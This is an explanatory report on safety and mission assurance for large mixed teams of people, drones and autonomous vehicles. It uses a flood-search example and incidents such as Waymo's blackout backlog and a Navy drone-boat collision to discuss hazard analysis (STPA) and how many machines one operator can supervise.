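# Safety and mission assurance for large mixed teams of people and autonomous systems

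## What does it mean to assure a team rather than a machine?

Assurance gives people justified confidence in a system they rely on. Safety assurance is confidence, backed by evidence, that the system will not cause unacceptable harm in a stated use. Mission assurance is confidence that it will complete its task despite faults, lost members and hostile conditions. Engineers developed both for single machines with known designs, such as rockets and satellites. But in a large team of drones, ground vehicles, software agents and people, the members differ from one another, they join and leave during the work, and the radio links between them drop out.

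Small mixed teams of people and robots are already in the field. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes exploration missions in which a single operator coordinated a mixed group of robots under real-world conditions. The software turned each point of interest into a task for a particular robot. According to the paper, nobody has yet fully achieved mission-level autonomy, in which robots generate, allocate and carry out objectives with no operator input. People therefore remain members of the team, and evidence about the machines alone covers only part of it.

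### A flood search

Suppose that a river has flooded a town and left people stranded on roofs. The search team consists of:

- 24 small drones, 12 from each of two makers, which look for people from the air;
- 6 ground vehicles, which carry supplies and bring people out where a road is passable;
- 3 operators in the field, who check what the cameras pick up and redirect the machines;
- a distant control centre, which divides the town into search areas and sets priorities;
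- a radio link between the field and the centre that comes and goes.

Engineers call such a team heterogeneous, a word that covers several separate differences. People work alongside machines, and an operator can tire, misread a screen or overrule a plan for a good reason that no software has recorded. The vehicles also differ, since a ground vehicle can stop for an hour while a hovering drone runs down its battery. The software may come from different makers. Two sets of drones may look identical on the operators' map, but if one maker measures altitude from the take-off point and the other from the ground below, the command "fly at 40 metres" can send them to different heights. A team could have any of these differences without the others, and evidence that it handles one safely does little to show that it handles the rest.

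### Safety against mission

NASA considers safety and mission success together. In *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2025) define safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment, and mission success as an outcome that meets the technical objectives. Each objective can have its own tolerance, for example a probability of losing the crew below 1 in 250, or at least a 90% chance of returning 10 kg of lunar soil to Earth. They also expect a mission to be as safe as reasonably practicable, so a programme that ignores a safer method within its budget and schedule falls short even if it meets every threshold.

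Safety and mission success can conflict. For example, a vehicle that stops whenever its software cannot establish that continuing is safe may not finish its mission. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) distinguish safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens) in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop on verifying such systems. They call a system passively safe if it stays safe while doing nothing. A search drone that stays parked is passively safe, but it cannot find anyone.

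The conflict arose on a city scale in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure hit nearly a third of the city and knocked out traffic signals. Waymo ran about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may also request a confirmation check before crossing. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over.

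A single car that waits for confirmation is behaving reasonably, but many cars waiting at once caused problems. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the fleet's operating system treats each car as independent. Smith also suggested that the company may have managed its queue of requests badly, which would make delays worse than a staff shortage alone could explain. Waymo's account confirms the backlog but does not settle whether poor queue management contributed to it.

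Whether stopping counts as safe depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. Halting in a live lane can look cautious if the analysis covers only the car, but the halted car is an obstacle to others on the street. In March 2026, a stopped Waymo in Austin, Texas, briefly blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting, until a police officer moved the car. Officials quoted in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) said that patient care had not suffered significantly. Regulators have since begun to use the wider boundary. Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, reported that in July the US road-safety agency gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, described a state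 rule that penalises companies for blockages longer than 30 minutes, which would not cover an incident as short as the one in Austin.

The same problem arises in the flood search. A ground vehicle that halts on the only dry road hits nobody, but it blocks the other five vehicles and any ambulance. A drone that lands whenever its position estimate degrades may land in the river.

### Authority, the edge and the missing link

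Definitions of autonomy often start with what a system can do. *Assured Autonomy*, a research programme on machines that learn run by the US defence research agency DARPA, defines autonomy as a system's ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. In *Future Defining Innovations*, Llorens, Hahn and colleagues (2021) use a definition from a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. Under this definition, autonomy results when somebody delegates a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. They conclude that no system is fully autonomous.

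Delegation is the more useful idea for assurance because engineers can write down the limits of what is delegated and check them. In the flood search, the centre might let each drone choose its own route and height inside an assigned area, while an operator still decides whether to send a ground vehicle into moving water. A drone may be able to fly outside its area, but it is not authorised to do so.

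That authority has to work at the edge, meaning on the on-board computers and among the nearby operators where the work happens, rather than in a distant control centre. *Assured autonomy* (Bagchi, Narayanan and Kott, Purdue University, 2023) describes edge networks that vary widely in speed and can vanish altogether. The machines must therefore keep working in what the military calls disrupted, disconnected, intermittent and low-bandwidth environments. An instruction from the flood centre may arrive late, twice or not at all.

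Each machine therefore needs a fallback, the behaviour it adopts when its communication link drops, its confidence falls too low or a function it needs fails. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work and the signal may drop. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land. Its engineers could analyse that behaviour for one drone in one kind of tunnel. The same workshop considered a French Army challenge in which operators in a vehicle work with several robots and must cross successive lines of territory undetected. In that challenge, it is still an open question what anyone can guarantee when a robot backtracks after losing communication, or when a robot and a drone disable a trap together.

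### Checking, and arguing from the checks

Engineers build confidence in a system through verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is right for the intended use. Testing whether a drone's thermal camera can pick out a warm, person-sized object from 40 metres is verification. Asking whether people who have spent hours in cold water still look warm from the air is validation. If they don't, the drone could pass its test and still miss them. Before verification and validation, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm, so that the specification covers them.

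Dezfuli and colleagues describe safety and mission success as emergent properties, which belong to the whole mission rather than to any component, and say that nobody can verify them objectively in the traditional sense. For example, only a long run of identical or equivalent missions could demonstrate that the chance of losing a crew is below 1 in 250. Spaceflight programmes and flood rescuers seldom get such a run.

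The usual answer is an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated context. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. For the flood search, the top claim might be that no drone will injure a person on the ground. Its writers would divide that into smaller claims, such as that the drones keep their distance from people and that a failing drone comes down slowly, and attach test results, analyses and maintenance records to each one. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step in the argument, which is difficult with a pile of test reports. In NASA's framework, the organisation that builds the system writes the case, and the organisation that commissioned it decides whether the case is good enough.

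Contracts and run-time assurance also matter when a system has many parts. A contract is a guarantee about how a component will behave, provided that stated assumptions about its surroundings hold. For example, a drone maker might guarantee that its drone will keep a minimum distance from obstacles as long as the wind stays below a given speed. Run-time assurance means monitoring the system while it operates and, when something goes wrong, either correcting it towards simpler behaviour known to be safe or switching to that behaviour outright.

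### From rockets to teams

Most of this practice comes from aerospace. Taverney, a retired US Air Force major general, traces systems engineering to 1954, when General Bernard Schriever and the engineer Simon Ramo put an independent group of engineers in charge of requirements, interfaces and configuration control for complex space systems. Mission assurance developed alongside it and emphasised checking that the finished product would perform. Independence became a formal principle at NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. GAO's *Space Program Safety* records that the presidential commission on the accident concluded that an effective safety organisation could have acted to prevent it, and that NASA created a separate safety and quality office that July. Its head reported directly to NASA's Administrator.

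The US Department of Defense also uses "mission assurance" in a broader sense. Its directive *Mission Assurance (MA)* (2016) concerns the continued function and resilience of capabilities and assets, and may leave out the reliability of weapon systems. Each drone in a flood team should work, and the search should continue when some fail, so the team needs both kinds of assurance.

Large numbers help with the second of those needs. Taverney argues that managers with dozens or a hundred small satellites can tolerate an occasional failure, and can test a random sample from the production line instead of every unit. The argument holds for the mission, but applies poorly to safety when the machines fly above people. Losing one drone in 24 may barely affect the search, but the falling drone could injure someone. Sampling also depends on the units being alike, so a sample of one maker's drones gives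 little evidence about the other's.

Fewer assurance methods are available for larger systems. In *Enterprise Mission Assurance Concepts*, a talk for the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space programmes, Crombie (2021) marked mission-assurance approaches as available for a single satellite and for a whole space system such as GPS. For a system of systems, in which satellites, control centres and ground stations work together, the entry was "some", and for anything larger it was "no". The difficulty begins when different kinds of system have to work as one, as they do in the flood team. The number of units alone does not explain it, since GPS has many satellites.

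### What a team takes away

Single-machine assurance assumes a fixed design. According to DARPA, current approaches assume that a system does not learn or evolve after deployment. The agency's programme aimed for continual assurance, which engineers give provisionally at design time, then monitor and update as the system and its surroundings change. A team may not have a fixed design even if none of its members learns, because its membership can change. The flood team can have 0 to 12 drones of each of two makes and 0 to 6 ground vehicles in service, which allows 13 × 13 × 7 = 1,183 combinations. A configuration is a particular combination of member types, numbers, software versions and human roles, so the number of possible configurations is higher still. Evidence from one configuration may not hold in another.

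Engineers also can't assume a known environment. The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that develops research agendas, ran workshops on the problem in 2019 and 2020. In the resulting report, *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) pointed out that autonomous systems work in environments that have no clear boundaries, can change abruptly and may contain adversaries. An assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so they wanted engineers to keep re-validating its assumptions after deployment. A lone driverless car already has this problem, but in a team each member is also part of every other member's environment. A drone in the flood search has 23 others around it even over empty fields in still air, and half of them run software that its maker has never seen.

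DARPA notes that existing standards developed mainly around systems with a human in the loop. A pilot or driver has a stable job, giving continuous attention to one machine. In the flood search, 3 people share 30 machines, and the decisions they must make change when the link to the centre drops. Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between a system and its operator can itself introduce failures with serious consequences, and that assurance has to be read "in the context of a team". For example, whether a drone's request for help is a sound precaution depends on how many other machines are requesting help from the same person at that moment.

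Bagchi, Narayanan and Kott take the argument furthest. As machines move towards the edge, they expect more direct communication between machines, more self-organisation and less dependence on central control, which would make unintended collective behaviour more likely. Some of it may be dangerous, and they do not rule out large-scale propagation and collapse. They are extrapolating from a trend and offer no incident data or experiments in support. Central control can also cause failures, as in San Francisco's blackout, when cars jammed the streets while waiting for answers from a central service. Without that dependence, the cars would not have to wait for the service, but they would have to settle among themselves which moves first.

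## How can machines that are each safe form an unsafe team?

A team can cause harm even when every member does what its designers intended. Engineers call this an emergent failure because the harm arises from how the members interact. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* states more generally that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even if no component has failed. In the flood search, both drone makers and the vehicle maker could present sound evidence about their own machines, and the team could still injure somebody.

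### How interaction goes wrong

Sometimes two machines react to the same situation in incompatible ways. Suppose that one maker's drones avoid a head-on collision by turning right, and another maker's drones turn left. Either rule works when both drones follow it, but if a northbound drone turns right and a southbound drone turns left, both turn east and may collide. Each maker could fly thousands of tests with its own drones and never discover the problem.

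Team members may also act on different or outdated information. Suppose a control centre marks a road as dry at 14:00 and sends the map to the field. At 14:10 the radio link drops. At 14:15 a river gauge shows a surge coming and the centre closes the road, but the message doesn't get through. An operator in the field then sends a ground vehicle down the road, and it is caught in the flood. The gauge worked, the centre reacted promptly and the operator followed the latest map available.

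Gaps in responsibility can come from sensible precautions. If two drones search adjoining areas, and each stays 20 metres inside its own boundary to avoid the other, they leave an unsearched strip 40 metres wide, enough to hold a row of houses. Overlaps in responsibility can lead to conflicting orders. Suppose two operators notice that a drone's battery is low. One orders it to land in a car park and the other, seconds later, orders it home. The drone follows the later order, runs out of power on the way and comes down over houses.

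A less visible gap appears when one member is authorised to act but another is responsible for the outcome. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) calls this an authority–responsibility mismatch. The responsible member has the extra work of monitoring the other. The review, written for NASA, describes a Pennsylvania State University simulation of a drone delivery service in which 5 vehicles made 60 flights in a day. One vehicle had a degraded battery, and the researchers varied who held which information and when the checks took place. No form of monitoring detected the degraded battery perfectly. When the workload rose, members delayed their checks until the results came too late to help. Such lapses usually go unnoticed while everything is going well.

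Teams also share resources, such as a radio channel, a road or an operator's attention. Suppose one drone finds people on a roof and starts sending video, and nearby drones come to help and send video too. The video shares a channel with the position reports that the drones use to avoid one another, and those reports begin to arrive three seconds late. If two drones are flying towards each other, each at 10 metres per second, they will be 30 metres closer together than their software calculates. In San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, there was too little capacity to answer robotaxis' requests for confirmation.

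Common-cause failures happen when several members share a dependency or meet the same condition. Suppose the 12 drones that measure height from the take-off point use pressure sensors. As a storm approaches, the air pressure falls by 2 hectopascals. The measured height rises by about 17 metres, so all 12 drones descend by that amount to hold their set height. Drones that should be at 40 metres are now at about 23, perhaps among power lines. An analyst who gave each drone an independent 1-in-100 chance of flying too low would put the chance of all 12 doing so at 1 in 10²⁴, but the real figure is closer to the chance of a storm. The other maker's drones, which measure from the ground below, stay at the correct height. Using machines from different makers therefore protects a team against some common causes, although it also makes incompatible reactions possible.

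In a cascade, one failure makes the next more likely. If 12 drones split a search area equally and one lands with a flat battery, the other 11 must each cover 9% more ground. They fly further, so their batteries run down sooner and another one lands. When six are left, each has twice its original share. Having drones take over a lost member's work helps keep the search going, but it also makes the remaining drones more likely to fail.

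In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (2026), the Norwegian researchers Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues describe problems of this kind in a five-day certification course for Valkyrie, a system with three types of drone. Operators managed up to three drones at a time and alternated between directing the mission and looking after the vehicles. When switching, they sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a remark from a peer, which delayed tasks. Alerts about new detections were sometimes so frequent that operators missed cues. The drones' fallbacks worked reliably when a link dropped or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensors the software would prioritise and whether a task would continue. The researchers belong to the institute that ran the course, and they had no comparison group. Their observations show that such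 problems occur with as few as three drones, but not how often.

### Drone boats off California

In July 2025, two autonomous boats from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, collided during a US Navy test off the coast of California. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and that, while officials tried to fix a software glitch, the other hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Based on the video, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat as apparently a Saronic Corsair and the other as apparently a BlackSea Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

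In an earlier accident, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive attributes the acceleration to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", sent by a human participant. On that account, the engine responded correctly to the command, but the command was dangerous because the vessel was under tow.

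The collision is well established, since two of Reuters' sources verified the videos, but the causes are not. Reuters' explanation came from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who blamed both accidents on faulty software as well as people's mistakes. Among the problems, this person said, the boats' own systems had at times failed to communicate with the external autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause doesn't establish that this software was at fault, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

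If the anonymous account is right, part of the problem lay at an interface between different companies' products. But several explanations would fit the collision, and each would call for a different remedy. The moving boat's sensors may have missed the stalled one. Its software may have detected the stalled boat but reacted too late. Or the people running the test may have had no quick way to stop one boat while working on another.

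Both types of boat have since seen more demanding use, though this does not explain what went wrong in 2025. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* that US forces used three Corsairs to attack a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran. Barrett (2026) also reports, in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, that the GARC took part in its first such exercise the same month.

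### Gridlock on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, crowds gathered in San Francisco to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo robotaxis were later stranded in traffic in the Presidio area, near the bridge. The bridge was closed, which made the congestion worse. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that several cars ran out of battery and crews had to tow them away. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that witnesses saw cars sit still for up to 20 minutes and that clearing them took several hours.

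An electric car uses power for its computers and sensors even when it isn't moving. If it stands in traffic for long enough, it can run out of charge and block the lane. The cars behind it then wait longer and use more of their own charge. That would be a cascade, with road space as the shared resource. The reports fit this explanation, but confirming it would take a record of each car's charge and when it stopped.

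The role of communications is also uncertain. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. Both explanations are plausible, but Koopman was describing how such fleets work and had not investigated that night's events. Waymo said only that extreme congestion had disrupted normal operations for "several" vehicles. Press accounts also conflict on whether a taxi carrying passengers caught fire after driving over a firework.

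### Why a list of faults isn't enough

Older methods of fault analysis focus on parts that break. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the effects. In fault tree analysis, they work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods are useful when broken parts cause the accidents and engineers know roughly how often those parts break.

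Neither method would easily find the head-on collision in the flood search. The list for each drone would include a failed motor, a blocked camera and a dead radio, but not turning left, because that is what the drone should do. The case where the 12 drones descend together would be just as hard to find, since every pressure sensor measures the pressure correctly.

The towing accident is a partial exception. Fault trees can include human errors, so a good analyst might have added "someone starts the engine by mistake". But the method doesn't prompt the analyst to consider when each command would be dangerous. Stensrud and colleagues argue that both older methods fall short on coordination failures because they treat safety only as a matter of reliability, when it also depends on control.

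### Starting from control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The analyst looks for ways a system could lose control of its own behaviour, whether or not anything has broken. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to a single operator supervising a group of drones, a simplified version of the flood search.

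The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders cannot accept. Johnson and colleagues listed loss of the mission, loss of life or permanent disabling injury, and loss of or damage to equipment. They then identified hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst-case environment. One hazard was drones flying too close together. Another was failing to complete the mission's tasks, which they linked to loss of life as well as loss of the mission. Likewise, people can die in a flood if a search misses an occupied roof. STPA can therefore cover safety and mission assurance in one analysis.

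The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The operator sets the mission's goals and approves or rejects plans. The fleet controller, which is software, writes the plans and sends tasks to the drones. Each drone's flight controller steers the aircraft. Commands travel down the diagram and feedback travels up. Every controller has a model of what it controls, which for the operator is a mental picture. An outdated map in the flood search is a model that no longer matches the world, and the diagram shows which feedback should have corrected it.

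In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command in the diagram could be unsafe. The table lists them for the operator's approval of a plan and for a drone's descent over a roof in the flood search.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Approving a plan | Descending over a roof |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The operator doesn't approve a plan that meets the objectives | The drone stays too high for its camera to tell a person from debris |
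| Giving it | The operator approves a plan that doesn't meet the objectives | The drone descends into power lines |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator approves a plan after the situation has changed | The drone descends before another has left the space below |
| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | Doesn't apply, because approval is a single event | The drone keeps descending until its downdraught hits the people |

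Finally, the analyst works out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. For the late approval, Johnson and colleagues found that a plan might become urgent while it waits for the operator's review, with no alert. In another scenario, the fleet controller revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing one version before the next arrives. Both can happen even when the operator is diligent and the software works as designed.

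The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 open questions. One recommendation was to alert the operator when a task becomes urgent, and another was to prevent the system from updating plans so often that the operator can't respond. Johnson and colleagues analysed an abstract design rather than a working system, so the scenarios are possibilities to design against, and the paper gives no estimate of how likely they are.

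### When several controllers share authority

That analysis had one operator and one fleet controller, with a clear chain of command between them. In the flood search, several operators and the control centre may be able to command the same machine. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, extended STPA to teams like this. They identified nine features of collaborative control:

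- controllers share authority, hand it over or gain and lose it during the work;
- they coordinate with peers, help complete one another's feedback loops and have to keep their understanding aligned;
- the hierarchy, the membership and the communication links change.

Kopeikin and colleagues looked for these features in 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet fielded tended to have more of them than systems already in use. They cautioned that the sample wasn't representative, but the finding suggests that designers are moving towards the arrangements that existing methods handle worst.

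The main change to STPA is in the third step, where the analyst looks for unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers instead of considering one controller's command at a time. If two controllers can each give or withhold each of two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations to check. A second list covers eight timing cases, such as one controller starting an action before the other ends a different one.

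One hazard in the flood search is a ground vehicle being in moving water with no drone watching for a rise in the level. If operators A and B can each send the vehicle across and can each post a drone over the crossing, three of the 16 possible combinations of their actions are hazardous. These are the combinations in which A, B or both send the vehicle and neither posts a drone. This could happen if A sends the vehicle, assuming that B has posted the drone.

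The timing cases include failures that the 16 combinations can't show. B may post a drone as agreed, then recall it to recharge before the vehicle is out of the water. The vehicle is then unwatched for the rest of the crossing, even though both operators gave the right commands.

The analyst would then look for causes, using the nine features as prompts. If authority changes hands, B may finish a shift and pass the drone to a third operator without mentioning the vehicle. If membership changes, a drone of the other make may take over the watch with a camera that can't measure water level. If a link drops, A's screen may still show a drone over the crossing several minutes after it has left.

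A sensible rule would let the vehicle enter only after a particular drone confirms that it is watching, and let the drone leave only after the vehicle reports that it is out. But the analyst has to examine the rule too. If the vehicle's radio fails in midstream, its report will never arrive, and the drone might hover until its battery runs out and it falls. The rule therefore needs an exception, which the analyst also has to check.

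Ordinary STPA could also have found the unwatched crossing, but only if an analyst had thought to list "operator A sends the vehicle when no drone is watching" as an unsafe control action. The extended method, STPA-Teaming, generates that combination automatically. In a doctoral thesis at MIT, Kopeikin (2024) applied it to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of any system tends to find something new, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the method.

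In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop applied the same extension to aircraft that must keep lasers pointed at each other in flight to communicate. The analysis also found that poor coordination, as well as ordinary component failure, could break the link. Both studies examined early-stage designs, where changes are cheap, so neither could show whether the method prevents accidents in service.

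### Emergence as a design goal

Researchers in swarm robotics object to treating emergence as a defect. A swarm is a group of fairly simple robots with no central controller, and its useful behaviour arises from each robot responding to its neighbours and surroundings. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) write in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* that swarm designers want emergent properties, which conventional engineering treats as bugs to fix. They also argue that swarms are robust because the robots are typically alike and have no fixed roles, so the others can reorganise when one fails. They say a swarm has no common-mode failure point because its control is decentralised.

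Emergent behaviour can be useful. If each drone in the flood search moves away from its nearest neighbour, the drones will spread out over the town, even though no drone has a plan for covering it and nobody has drawn up search areas. Eliminating emergent behaviour would mean losing this ability.

The claim about common failures is harder to accept in full. Removing the central controller removes one thing that every robot depends on, but similar robots usually run the same software and carry the same sensors, so a flaw or a change in the weather can still affect all of them together. The 12 drones with pressure sensors would descend together with or without a central controller.

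The same rule can also produce both good and bad collective behaviour. Suppose designers want drones to gather around people in need, so they make each drone move towards any place where a neighbouring drone has detected a person. In open country, this brings several cameras to someone who needs help. In a crowded street, it could bring a dozen drones over one roof, where they may collide and their noise would drown out people calling for help.

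Winfield and colleagues don't deny any of this. They want designers to assess risks for each robot and for the swarm as a whole, including whether emergent behaviour could physically harm people and whether a failure of that behaviour could make operation unsafe. They knew of no commercial deployments of swarms when they wrote, so the argument for robustness rests on research demonstrations and the logic of the design. This argument also applies best to robots of one kind, and the flood team is mixed.

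If collective behaviour is the purpose of the system, as the swarm view holds, engineers have to state which collective outcomes are acceptable rather than simply forbid unplanned ones. For example, they might specify that no more than three drones may hover over one roof. Because swarm behaviour usually has a random element, they will often also have to state how frequently a limit may be broken. Hazard analysis is still needed to work out which outcomes would be harmful before anyone can set the limits.

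### What hazard analysis can miss

STPA takes skill and time. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) recommends about 40 hours of hands-on instruction before people apply it to a real system. The analysis itself then takes more effort than the training. Johnson and colleagues' 130 scenarios came from an abstract model with a single operator, and every design change made in response to a scenario needs a new analysis.

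Teams make this much worse because the combinations multiply. The flood search has 34 controllers, counting the 30 machines, 3 operators and control centre. If each had just two commands that it could give or withhold, there would be 2⁶⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁰. Most would be irrelevant or equivalent to one another, so Kopeikin used an algorithm that groups controllers and commands at a higher level of abstraction and automates part of the search. This makes the analysis feasible, but it can hide a difference between two drones if the analyst puts both in the same group. For example, one drone may turn left and the other right to avoid a collision, but the higher-level description of both actions is "avoid collision".

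Analysts also have difficulty knowing whether they have found every cause of an unsafe action. They can check every command in the diagram against all four kinds of unsafe action, but they have no such checklist for causes. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that newcomers may get stuck at this step and proposes a more formal structure that would help reviewers find gaps. Neogi and colleagues note that analysts using STPA-Teaming still rely on rules of thumb to derive new scenarios.

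Even a perfect search covers only what is in the model. Neogi and colleagues describe work at Iowa State University which found that engineers can't trust an analysis as evidence of safety if the design model omits a dangerous scenario. If the flood team's diagram leaves out the river gauge, even systematic checking won't reveal that the gauge's warning might not arrive. Neogi and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a way to rule out unpleasant surprises when new kinds of human-machine team go into service. They would keep people able to intervene, with enough time, awareness and skill to do it.

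The safety requirements that come out of a hazard analysis also have to be implemented in software. "No vehicle may cross unwatched" is clear to a person, but a programmer needs to know how close the drone must be, how recent its last image must be and what to do when the image is blurred. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from a research consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, states that no current method links system-level requirements of this kind to software requirements that engineers can verify. It describes the safety assessment of autonomous systems as an open basic research problem. The project exists to work on that problem, so its researchers have some interest in stressing the gap, but the examples above suggest the gap is real.

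Finally, the team may keep learning after the analysis is finished. Neogi and colleagues describe an experimental software co-pilot that learned when a pilot wanted to be warned that position sensors disagreed. The researchers trained it with a scripted pilot and stopped after 50 trials, by which time its preferences had settled. But the result was sensitive to the starting values, so different ones could have led to different warning thresholds. An analyst could correctly say that every version warns the pilot when the sensors disagree without knowing the threshold at which any of them would do so.

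People also learn. An analysis of the flood search might depend on an operator reading each plan before approving it. After 200 sound plans in a row, a tired operator may start approving them at a glance. That check would then be gone, even though the software and the control diagram had not changed.

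## How many machines can one person supervise?

In the flood search, 3 operators supervise 30 machines, or 10 each. Whether 10 is too many depends on how often a machine needs help, how long the help takes and whether several machines need it at once. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one operator can supervise without performance becoming unacceptable.

### The fan-out formula

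The usual estimate depends on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a machine alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get the machine working acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy.

Suppose an operator can leave a drone alone for 10 minutes and then has to spend 1 minute redirecting it. During those 10 minutes there is time for ten other one-minute interactions, so the operator can look after ten more drones as well as the first:

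FO = NT/IT + 1 = 10/1 + 1 = 11

Fan-out therefore rises when robots tolerate more neglect or need shorter interactions, as Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, pointed out.

On these figures, an operator in the flood search could manage up to 11 machines. But even 10 would keep the operator busy for 10 minutes in every 11, or 91% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Each operator could manage at most 7 machines and stay under that level.

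The formula also assumes that the machines are alike and independent of one another, that they need help one at a time, and that the operator notices each problem immediately. None of these assumptions holds in the flood search. A ground vehicle at the edge of moving water takes longer to deal with than a drone that has drifted off its route. If a drone has to watch the vehicle cross, the operator has to think about the two together. Ten machines form 45 possible pairs, and the operator has to know which few matter at any moment.

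Researchers disagree about whether fan-out is a ceiling. Cummings and Mitchell treat it as an ideal upper bound. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as large as the fan-out estimate, and that this maximum depends on how much the two times vary and on the order in which the person serves the robots. The disagreement is probably about how much harm waiting does. A ground robot surveying a field can sit idle until its turn comes, and the team may still cover more ground with it than without it, but a drone with a low battery can't wait. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) introduced a model that they report is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

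### Adding the time machines spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another machine or has not noticed that this one needs help. If the drones in the example wait 1.5 minutes on average, fan-out falls from 11 to 10/2.5 + 1 = 5, half the number of machines each operator must supervise in the flood search.

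An experiment tested how much waiting matters in practice by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. The experiment compared four versions of the software, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

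Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% with the most automated version of the software and by up to 67% with other versions. Problems that the operator hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

One version, which highlighted busy periods in the coming schedule and recommended changes to relieve them, did surprisingly badly. It was meant to save operators' attention, but they became fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The finding that unnoticed problems wasted more time than queues is based on all 12 people.

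The corrected formula is also limited, because the time a machine spends in a queue depends on how many other machines there are. Predicting what would happen with 40 drones requires a model of the queue, since a waiting time measured with four drones wouldn't carry over.

### When everybody asks at once

In a hypothetical fleet of 300 driverless vehicles with 8 remote operators, each vehicle drives for 30 minutes on average before it needs help, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. The fleet makes about 9.8 requests a minute, which keeps 4.9 operators busy, or about 61% of the 8. If the requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 1.5 seconds.

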